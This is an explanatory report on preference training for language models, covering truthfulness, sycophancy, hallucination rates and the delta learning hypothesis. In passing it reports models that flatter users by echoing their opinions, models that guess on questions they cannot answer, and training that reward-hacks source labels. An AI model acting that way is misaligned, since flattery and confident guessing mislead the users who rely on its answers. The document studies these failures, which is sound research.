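Two undesirable traits increased with size in early language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Models learn these misconceptions by imitating human text, and larger models imitate it more closely. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them, a behavior known as sycophancy. A rule that always prefers the larger model would have rewarded both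 the misconceptions and the sycophancy.

These findings describe the models of their time, and later training has changed the pattern. In Kim and colleagues' own TruthfulQA results, whether the larger version does better depends on the model family. Dolly-v2, fine-tuned on 15,000 human-written examples, picked the true answer 24.2% of the time at 7 billion parameters but only 15.2% at 12 billion. Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, improved from 52.5% at 7 billion parameters to 63.3% at 13 billion. The fine-tuning data may not fully explain the difference, because the two families also started from different base models, but size alone clearly didn't determine which version did better.

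Training can also change how sycophantic a model is without changing its size. Maiya and colleagues trained the same small models to take on different characters, and the flourishing character was less inclined to flatter than the loving one. A developer comparing two current models would therefore have to measure their truthfulness and flattery rather than infer them from the number of parameters.

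### Guessing among the strongest models

Current models still differ greatly in what they do when they can't answer a factual question correctly, and these differences don't follow the order of their general ability. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model's *accuracy* is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

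The two measures ranked models differently from the start. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first once wrong answers counted against a model, mainly because it guessed less. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had recorded, at 1%. Anthropic's far larger Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, at 65%. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that never answered would score zero. But on questions that neither model can answer, the small model's response would usually be more honest.

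The differences among the leading models were nearly as large in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Tested | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which found that GPT-6 Astra's lower rate didn't come with lower accuracy. The figures for Google's two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision that dropped questions most models could already answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability and had the second-highest factual accuracy of any model. It still guessed on more than half of the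 questions it couldn't answer correctly. The change of questions makes its rate hard to compare with its predecessor's, but the gap between it and the Gemini models is too large for the change to matter.

Suppose a developer in October 2026 had ranked sources by accuracy and always preferred Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model at the time, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which amounts to the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was 46 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with the published accuracy of the first and hallucination rate of the second, these scores give approximate shares for each kind of response. If all questions are treated alike, the best-fitting reward is then:

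| Response | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Density ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 58.6% | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 22% | 4.6% | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| Partial or no answer | 10% | 36.8% | 0.27 | −1.30 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. A wrong answer is therefore the strongest sign that a response came from the preferred source, and it scores 1.42 points more than a correct one. Preferring Gemini 4 Carbon instead would flip the signs of all three scores, so declining to answer would score higher than answering correctly.

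A real reward model often can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers about obscure facts, so it would probably learn to reward responses for committing to an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 commits on 90% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon on about 63%, so the reward model would score any committed answer 1.66 points above a partial answer or none. A policy trained on that reward would stop acknowledging gaps in its knowledge, even though the developer had chosen the more knowledgeable model as the preferred source.

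## Weak models over weaker ones: learning from the quality gap

A developer who always labels the stronger of two models' answers as preferred usually wants the model in training, the student, to become more like the stronger one. Geng and colleagues argue that the stronger model doesn't have to be better than the student. In their experiments, students improved when trained on pairs in which both answers came from models no better than themselves, as long as the chosen answers were better than the rejected ones. If this holds generally, developers can keep improving a model even when they have no stronger source for it to learn from.

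### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues call their claim the *delta learning hypothesis*, after the difference in quality, or delta, between two answers. With $u(x,y)$ as the quality of an answer, it states that for a model $M$ there are natural preference pairs with $u(x,y_w) > u(x,y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ already writes, so SFT on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
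2. Preference training on the pair makes $M$ better than the chosen answer.

The hypothesis only claims that such pairs exist. It doesn't claim that every gap in quality teaches something useful.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs whose answers were written by many models. The researchers removed every answer written by a model that ranked near or above the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a public leaderboard, then trained two Llama models on what was left. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

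### Two controlled tests

Next, Geng and colleagues set the quality gap themselves. In one test, they defined an answer's quality as the number of sections with bold headings, which a program can count. The student, the 3-billion-parameter Llama, wrote 5.9 such sections per answer before training.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
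|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the student to imitate answers with three sections made it write fewer sections. Training it to prefer three sections to two made it write 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. This fits the formula for DPO's target, which amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. The pairs show which direction is better but not where to stop. That does no harm when the trait is correctness, which can't exceed 100%, but it does when too much of the trait makes answers worse, as with headings.

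The other test used real differences in quality. The student was Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 50,000 prompts, its own answer was labeled as chosen and an answer from Llama 3.2 3B as rejected, so no chosen answer could be better than what the student already wrote. DPO raised the student's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. With the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were the chosen ones, the average fell to 63.2.

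A gain of 0.4 points is small, and the student got worse on one of the eight benchmarks. But the reversed labels make the result more convincing, because they rule out the possibility that any DPO training on these answers would have helped.

### Matching Tülu 3 without strong models

The main experiment starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. Geng and colleagues used the size rule instead of GPT-4o's scoring. They also generated the answers with two small models from one family instead of the original strong models, some of which have more than 70 billion parameters. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

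| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original data, judged by GPT-4o | – | – | 63.0 |

The best of the weak-model datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original's. Even answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which scores 11.4 points lower than the student, improved the student by 2.1 points when paired with answers from a still weaker model.

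An average score can hide benchmarks on which the chosen model was better than the student. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 is ordinary learning from a stronger source. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives a cleaner example. The student scored 76.0 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 75.7, but training on the Llama pairs raised the student's score to 81.5.

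The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model rates answers to open-ended requests. The student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, well above the chosen model's 17.8. This benchmark accounts for more than a third of the average gain. Without it, the students trained on the weak-model data and the original data both average 66.1. The parity with Tülu 3 therefore doesn't depend on the judge model's ratings, though part of the improvement over the starting model does.

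GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the size-based labels in the best of these datasets, but using its labels instead brought no overall benefit. When Geng and colleagues trained a student on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs, it averaged 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 with size-based labels. GPT-4o's labels did help on TruthfulQA, where the student scored 62.4 instead of 57.7.

The recipe also matched judged data for another student, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the recipe and reached 54.8 with its original preference data. However, Curci and colleagues failed to reproduce this match with other students and other pairs of models.

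### How large the gap should be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which make 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on preference data from each pair and had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model's score rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data lies on the same curve. Its gap and that of the much weaker data are both past the point where a larger gap stops helping, which helps explain why the weaker data could match it.

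Two of the 21 model pairs made the student worse. Both used a 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen answers, with the rejected answers coming from a 32-billion model in one pair and a 14-billion model in the other. In both pairs, the rejected answers were much better than the student's usual answers. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since the weaker of two strong models with similar ability will often give the better answer to an individual prompt.

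The sweep also compares DPO with imitation by SFT. SFT helped only when the source was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger the source was. With DPO, once the chosen model had reached the student's level, making it stronger made little difference. The best student trained by DPO on the 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the one trained by SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's. But the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been trained to imitate people and GPT-4o, so it may have had little left to gain from more imitation.

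### A proof for linear classifiers

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space. A model is another direction $\theta$, used in the same way to guess the label. Its accuracy depends only on its angle to the truth:

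$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta,\theta^*)$$

A model with $\alpha = 0$ guesses at random, and one with $\alpha = 0.81$ is right 80% of the time.

The student starts with alignment $\alpha_0$. Two teachers, with alignments $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, each label every input, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the worse teacher's $y_r$:

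$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, even if that label happens to be wrong. Averaged over all inputs, these steps point along the difference between the two teachers' directions:

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

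Each teacher's direction is the sum of a part along the truth and a part at right angles to it, which represents the teacher's errors. In the difference between the two teachers' directions, the part along the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however weak the two teachers are.

The errors can still spoil the result. Let $e_0$ be the error part of the student's own direction (scaled to length one), and $e_v$ the error part of $v$. Training improves the student if

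$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle \;>\; 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's errors. A positive second term is harmful because training reinforces the student's errors.

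High dimension matters because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The signal is then 0.096. If the errors are random, the second term has a typical size of 0.2 in 10 dimensions, about twice the signal, but only 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student, and language models have billions of parameters.

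The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. In this example, with all errors at right angles to each other, the student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy by moving along $v$. If training continues past that point, accuracy falls and the student's direction approaches $v$, which is only 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The student would do better if the teachers had similar errors, because shared errors cancel in the difference. If the cosine between the two teachers' error parts were 0.9, the student could reach 81.6%. This may be one advantage of taking both teachers from the same model family.

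The claim that most pairs of teachers work assumes that, apart from how accurate the teachers are, their errors are random. Real models learn from similar text, so a student may share errors with the preferred teacher that the weaker one doesn't make. Two models can also differ consistently in style, such as how often they use bold text, and adding dimensions doesn't make that difference random. The proof also leaves out DPO's reference model and the logistic function in its loss. It predicts that a wider gap always helps more, so it can't explain the plateau that Geng and colleagues found in language models.

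### Reasoning models and the gap within a pair

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They distinguish the *generator-level delta*, the difference in ability between the two models, from the *sample-level delta*, the difference in quality between the two answers in one pair. They trained a student model, Nemotron-8B, using 16,500 mathematics problems as prompts.

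The first experiment compared weak and strong data. In each weak pair, a response from the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called s1 was chosen over one from the 3-billion-parameter version, without checking either answer. In each strong pair, a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, was chosen over an incorrect one. DPO on either dataset improved the student by a similar amount. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the student worse, which isn't surprising, since that model solves 18.5% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition and the student solves 61%.

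Lee and colleagues then kept the smallest s1 model as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics barely changed, perhaps because the student was already good at it. Scores in science and programming, which were absent from the training problems, rose steadily. A judge rated the reasoning in each answer from 1 to 5, and the average gap between chosen and rejected answers in *step coherence* (whether each step follows from the one before) grew from 0.96 to 2.08. The researchers credit the wider gap for the gains. But because the rejected source stayed the same, the gap widened only as the chosen answers improved, so the experiment can't show whether the gains came from the wider gap or from the better chosen answers.

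The researchers also tested whether the quality gap is a difference between right and wrong answers. Using solutions written entirely by Nemotron-4B, they built pairs for the same 3,500 problems in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. Every combination, even preferring a wrong answer to a right one, improved the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The score rose most with correct over incorrect and least with incorrect over incorrect.

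Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results from the reversed pairs, where the reasoning behind the wrong answer was presumably worse too. The student also improved in two combinations where both answers came from one model and were equally correct, so nothing obvious separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. The researchers kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which can produce a small gain by itself. These results are therefore weak evidence that a student can learn from reversed labels, especially since reversal lowered the scores in Geng and colleagues' test.

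The within-pair gap was more useful for choosing data. From the pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter s1 model's answer was labeled better than the 3-billion-parameter one's, Lee and colleagues picked those with the largest judged gaps. Training on the top 5,000 worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and the top 1,000 raised scores on difficult mathematics by up to 2.3 points. Step coherence was the most reliable criterion, although 87% of the 1,000 pairs selected by it were also among the top 1,000 for the coherence of the overall strategy. This method needs a judge to score every answer, which loses much of the saving from labeling by source.

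### The gap or the chosen answer

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) start from the same model as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that how well DPO works depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers, and much less on the rejected ones. They collected five answers to each of about 41,600 prompts and ranked them with a large reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. The last column is the average score on GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

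| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. A follow-up experiment kept the chosen answers identical and used worse rejected ones, which widened the gap between them from 1.92 to 3.54 points on the reward model's scale and raised the benchmark score from 31.6 to 33.0. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen answers raised the score from 24.3 to 33.0.

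The other four tests support Pan and colleagues less clearly. On those tests, changing the chosen answers shifted scores by about three points, and changing the rejected answers shifted them by about two. High over worst, which has a wide gap, also beat best over high, which has better chosen answers but a narrow gap. Better chosen answers should help most on AlpacaEval 2, because it measures a judge model's preferences and a reward model trained on general preferences selects answers by a similar standard.

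Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the student keeps writing new rejected answers, as in several of the human-over-model methods. On average, lowering the probability of a random sample of the student's own answers moves the student in no particular direction, because each answer is sampled in proportion to its probability. For small $\beta$, this leaves only the pull towards the chosen answers and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so DPO becomes roughly SFT. Consistent with this, SFT on the best answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6, with even smaller differences on the other tests. But the argument requires the student to write the rejected answers. In delta learning a weaker model writes them, so lowering their probability does move the student in a particular direction.

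The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues also found that the gain is limited when a very weak model writes the chosen answers, and that widening the quality gap stops helping after a point. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may all lie beyond that point, though their reward model's scale can't be converted to GPT-4o's. The papers do disagree on whether better chosen answers keep helping once they reach the student's level.

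Sun and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on seven pairs of weaker models. Before training, it scored 72.5 on reasoning tests and 50.7 on search tasks.

| Task | Chosen over rejected model | Chosen model's score | Lead over rejected model | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion over 1.5 billion | 67.2 | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| Reasoning | Qwen3, 4 billion over 1.7 billion | 62.7 | 9.3 | 2.2 |
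| Reasoning | Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 58.7 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Search | Search-R1, 7 billion over 3 billion | 47.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Search | AceSearcher, 7 billion over 3 billion | 45.8 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Search | Qwen3, 4 billion over 1.7 billion | 44.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Search | Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 42.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 |

Every pair of models improved a student that was better than both of them, as the hypothesis predicts. SFT on the answers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 made the student worse, so imitation can't explain the gains. But a larger lead of the chosen model over the rejected one did not reliably bring a larger gain. The Llama pair had the largest lead on search tasks and the smallest gain, and on both kinds of task the strongest chosen model brought the largest gain. Seven pairs are too few to settle the matter, and the model families differ in more than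 strength, but the results suggest that gaps within different families can't be compared directly.

Sun and colleagues also found that preferring the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model to the 3-billion-parameter one lowered the student's score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Both models had learned to search with a simulated search engine that made the task harder as training went on. The researchers suspect that the simulation gave the two models tasks of different difficulty, so they learned different skills rather than the same skill to different degrees.

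A student can learn different behaviors from different pairs. The Search-R1 pair made the student adapt its searches far more often but almost stop verifying information, while the Qwen3 pair had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues trained a separate set of add-on weights on each pair and then merged the sets. With three reasoning pairs, this raised the student's average to 79.3, compared with 77.2 for the best single pair and 74.9 for training on all three datasets at once.

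### Use in open reasoning models

Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training and relied on SFT and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of the same name, lists one exception, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which was trained with SFT and preference training but no reinforcement learning. It also cites SmolLM3 as a precedent for pairing answers from models of different reasoning ability.

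The developers of Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, built their preference data this way. For 200,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, both with their reasoning written out. The developers had a practical reason to avoid their usual judged data, which requires a varied pool of models. Few models with visible reasoning were openly available. (For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, they combined the size rule with judged pairs.)

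The next table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter version from late in development.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Student before preference training | 70.3 |
| Student after SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Student after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Imitating the larger Qwen3 lowered the student's score on every benchmark, even though that model is far better. *Olmo 3* suggests that the student had already learned from better reasoning during SFT. This case supports the claim that a student can still learn from a contrast after imitation has stopped working, but it doesn't test weak answers over weaker ones, because the chosen source was 13 points ahead.

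The gains were mostly in mathematics, logic and programming. The student's AIME 2025 score rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning later raised the IFEval score above its original level. In single runs, reinforcement learning also reached a higher average score with DPO first (74.1) than without it (71.9).

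Before training, the developers removed chosen answers that were on irrelevant topics, such as requests for images, or that revealed the teacher's identity, for example by mentioning another developer. Without this filter, Olmo might have learned to introduce itself as Qwen. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because they thought a mistake there might provide a useful contrast. As a result, any remaining mention of another developer appears only in the rejected answers, and the student learns from the labels to avoid it. The developers probably want this, but it results from the filter and not from the difference in reasoning ability between the two models.

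## Length, style and safety: the shortcuts that source labels teach

Geng and colleagues matched the results of two judged datasets using answers from just two small models. Curci and colleagues tried the same approach in October 2026 with seven other students and five other pairs of models. Every student gained less, on average, from a single pair of models than from judged data. They suggest this is because two fixed models always differ in features such as length and formatting, and the student learns those features instead of what makes an answer good.

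### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how accurately a classifier identifies the chosen answer when it sees only one feature of the answers. The accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two sources' frequencies of that feature. The formula comes from counting how often the classifier is right if it picks the answer with the feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it.

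In the bold-text example, only A's answer is bold in 60% of the pairs, only B's is bold in 5%, and the other 35% are ties. The classifier is right in the first 60% plus half of the ties, or 77.5% of the pairs. The same calculation for correctness gives 65%. The ideal value is 50% for a feature that the student should ignore.

The proof assumes that the two models write independently, but the formula doesn't need this. The share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one has it, always equals the difference between the feature's frequencies in chosen and rejected answers. The formula therefore holds for any preference dataset, including one labeled by judges, if A stands for the chosen answers and B for the rejected ones. The problem with a single pair of models is that nothing makes the two frequencies similar.

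Collecting more answers from the same two models would only make the estimate of this accuracy more precise. With 1,000 pairs, the result for bold text would typically fall within one percentage point of 77.5%, and with 100,000 pairs, within a tenth of a point.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide a strong shortcut. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about programming. Model A uses bold in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its programming answers, while model B uses it in 30% and 70%. Both models use bold in half of their answers, so a classifier that sees only whether an answer uses bold does no better than chance. A classifier that also uses the subject is right 75% of the time, because bold text points to A in mathematics and to B in programming. The student can learn both rules.

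Taking answers from a pool of models and having a judge choose between them weakens such shortcuts. The model that uses more bold text sometimes writes the better answer and sometimes the worse one, so bold text appears in both preferred and rejected answers. If a feature is unrelated to quality and the judge considers only quality, the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers disappears. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in length will remain if stronger models generally write longer answers.

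### Single pairs against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference dataset of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The original answers came from many models, and a judge ranked them. For each pair of models, the researchers generated new answers to the same prompts and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They trained each student for 1,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs.

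The students were six released chat models and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after SFT, which the prompts were designed for. The table shows how many percentage points training added to each model's average score, which covers seven tests for the chat models and four for OLMo 2. The last column, discussed below, is for a dataset with answers from nine models and no judge.

| Student | Judged pool | Qwen3, 4 billion over 0.6 billion | Average of five pairs | Nine models |
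|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 3.18 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 3.83 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 2.64 | −1.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.52 | −0.71 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 1.77 | 0.76 | – | – |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 4.80 | 0.46 | −0.14 | – |

The gap is largest for OLMo 2, at −0.14 against +4.80, so prompts that didn't suit the students can't be the only reason single pairs did badly. For Mistral, which gained little from any data, two of the five single pairs did slightly better than the judged pool.

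About half of the gap between the two datasets comes from IFEval, which tests instruction following. On that test, the judged pool added 8.8 points on average across the six chat models, while the Qwen3 pair added nothing.

### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest habit to measure. The next table shows how often the chosen answer was longer, the median difference in characters, and the change in test scores. The fourth column gives the average across the four chat models that Curci and colleagues trained on all five pairs.

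| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer longer | Median difference | Four chat models | OLMo 2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55% | 64 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion over 0.6 billion | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion over 0.6 billion | 81% | 524 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion over 9 billion | 87% | 723 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion over 1 billion | 48% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
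| OLMo 2, 32 billion over 1 billion | 44% | −8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, a student could predict most labels just by favoring the longer answer. The OLMo 2 pairs lack this shortcut but also did much worse than the judged pool, so length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had already reduced the influence of length by dividing each answer's implied score by its number of tokens, so that a long answer can't score high merely by adding up a tiny advantage over many words.

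Curci and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones by their formatting. They recorded 11 features of answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems, such as bold text, bullet points, numbered lists, a boxed final answer and the number of mathematical symbols, but excluded length. They measured the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, which would be 50% for guessing. It was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with almost no difference in length, and 100% for another pair, which they selected to show how extreme the problem can become.

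Some of these markers may be part of the format that the task requires. A larger model may follow format instructions more reliably, in which case the marker is partly a sign of quality. Curci and colleagues argue that both models would use any required markers, so the markers couldn't help tell the answers apart, but this is true only if both models follow the instructions equally well.

In DPO training, *reward accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the student gives the chosen answer a higher implied score than the rejected one. On average, it was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the judged pool, but test scores were lower. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the training reward rises without a matching improvement on tests.

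Their argument assumes that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is the same in both datasets. That is doubtful, because the answers are new. Qwen3-32B probably beats Qwen3-0.6B by a wider and more consistent margin than the one between two answers from a mixed pool, and a wider margin would also raise the reward accuracy. The figure shows that the single-pair labels were easier to learn, but not which differences the student used.

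### Nine models instead of two

If fixed pairs cause the problem, using a larger variety of models should reduce it even without a judge. To test this, Curci and colleagues had to rank models from different families, where size is a poor guide. For example, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters does much better than Qwen1.5 with 4 billion. Curci and colleagues therefore sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test. For each prompt, they drew two tiers at random and one model from each, then marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen.

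As the first table shows, three of the four students gained more from the nine-model dataset than from the average single pair, but much less than from the judged pool. Almost all of the improvement came from IFEval. On the other six tests combined, two students did better with the nine-model dataset than with single pairs, and two did worse.

The researchers ranked the models by IFEval score, so this dataset favored answers from models that follow instructions well. They note that none of the test's questions entered the training data. Even so, the gain may come partly from the new ordering rather than the variety of models. A cleaner comparison uses a smaller pool that combined seven of the eight models from the original pairs and kept the size rule. This pool beat the average single pair by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three students and did no better for the fourth.

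The nine-model dataset doesn't remove the shortcut either. The three top models always supply chosen answers, the three bottom models always supply rejected ones, and within any pair of models, the same one is always chosen. A student that learned to recognize all nine styles could therefore still predict every label. In a judged pool, either model in a pair can supply the chosen answer, so recognizing the models isn't enough. This may be one reason variety alone recovered only part of the gap.

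### Why two teams reached opposite results

The two studies are most comparable in their tests on OLMo 2, though the experiments differ in several ways. Geng and colleagues' recipe slightly outperformed the judged data on the 7-billion-parameter version, while Curci and colleagues' pairs did not improve the 1-billion-parameter version.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
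| Students | Tülu 3 (8 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), both after SFT | Six chat models (1.5 to 8 billion) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) after SFT |
| Prompts | Those of Tülu 3 and the larger OLMo 2 | Those of the smallest OLMo 2 |
| Models that wrote the answers | Mainly Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | Five pairs from Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 |
| Answers that hit the length limit | Kept | Discarded |
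| Pairs in each training step | 32 | 128 |
| Learning rates | $5\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ | At first $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, later down to $10^{-8}$ |
| Choice of the final run | Best settings, then best of five random seeds | Best settings on a separate set of tests |

Training may hurt a student when the rejected answers are better than its own. Geng and colleagues suspected that such answers make a student unlearn good behaviour. In three of Curci and colleagues' five pairs, the rejected answers came from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 or from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a further-trained version of the OLMo 2 student. These two models solve 79.5% and 67.5% of the GSM8K problems, while the student solves 51.9%. The student's average fell with these three pairs and rose slightly with the other two. Geng and colleagues' rejected model, by contrast, was weaker on average than both of their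 students. But this explanation doesn't fit the four chat models, which gained most from one of the OLMo 2 pairs.

How a dataset handles overlong answers may matter too. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 777. They think this is because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Such answers are real failures, so the labels that reject them are correct and useful. Curci and colleagues removed truncated answers to avoid bias, which also removed clear failures like these. Geng and colleagues' students may still have faced a length shortcut, because a few very long answers can raise the rejected average even if the chosen answer is longer in most pairs.

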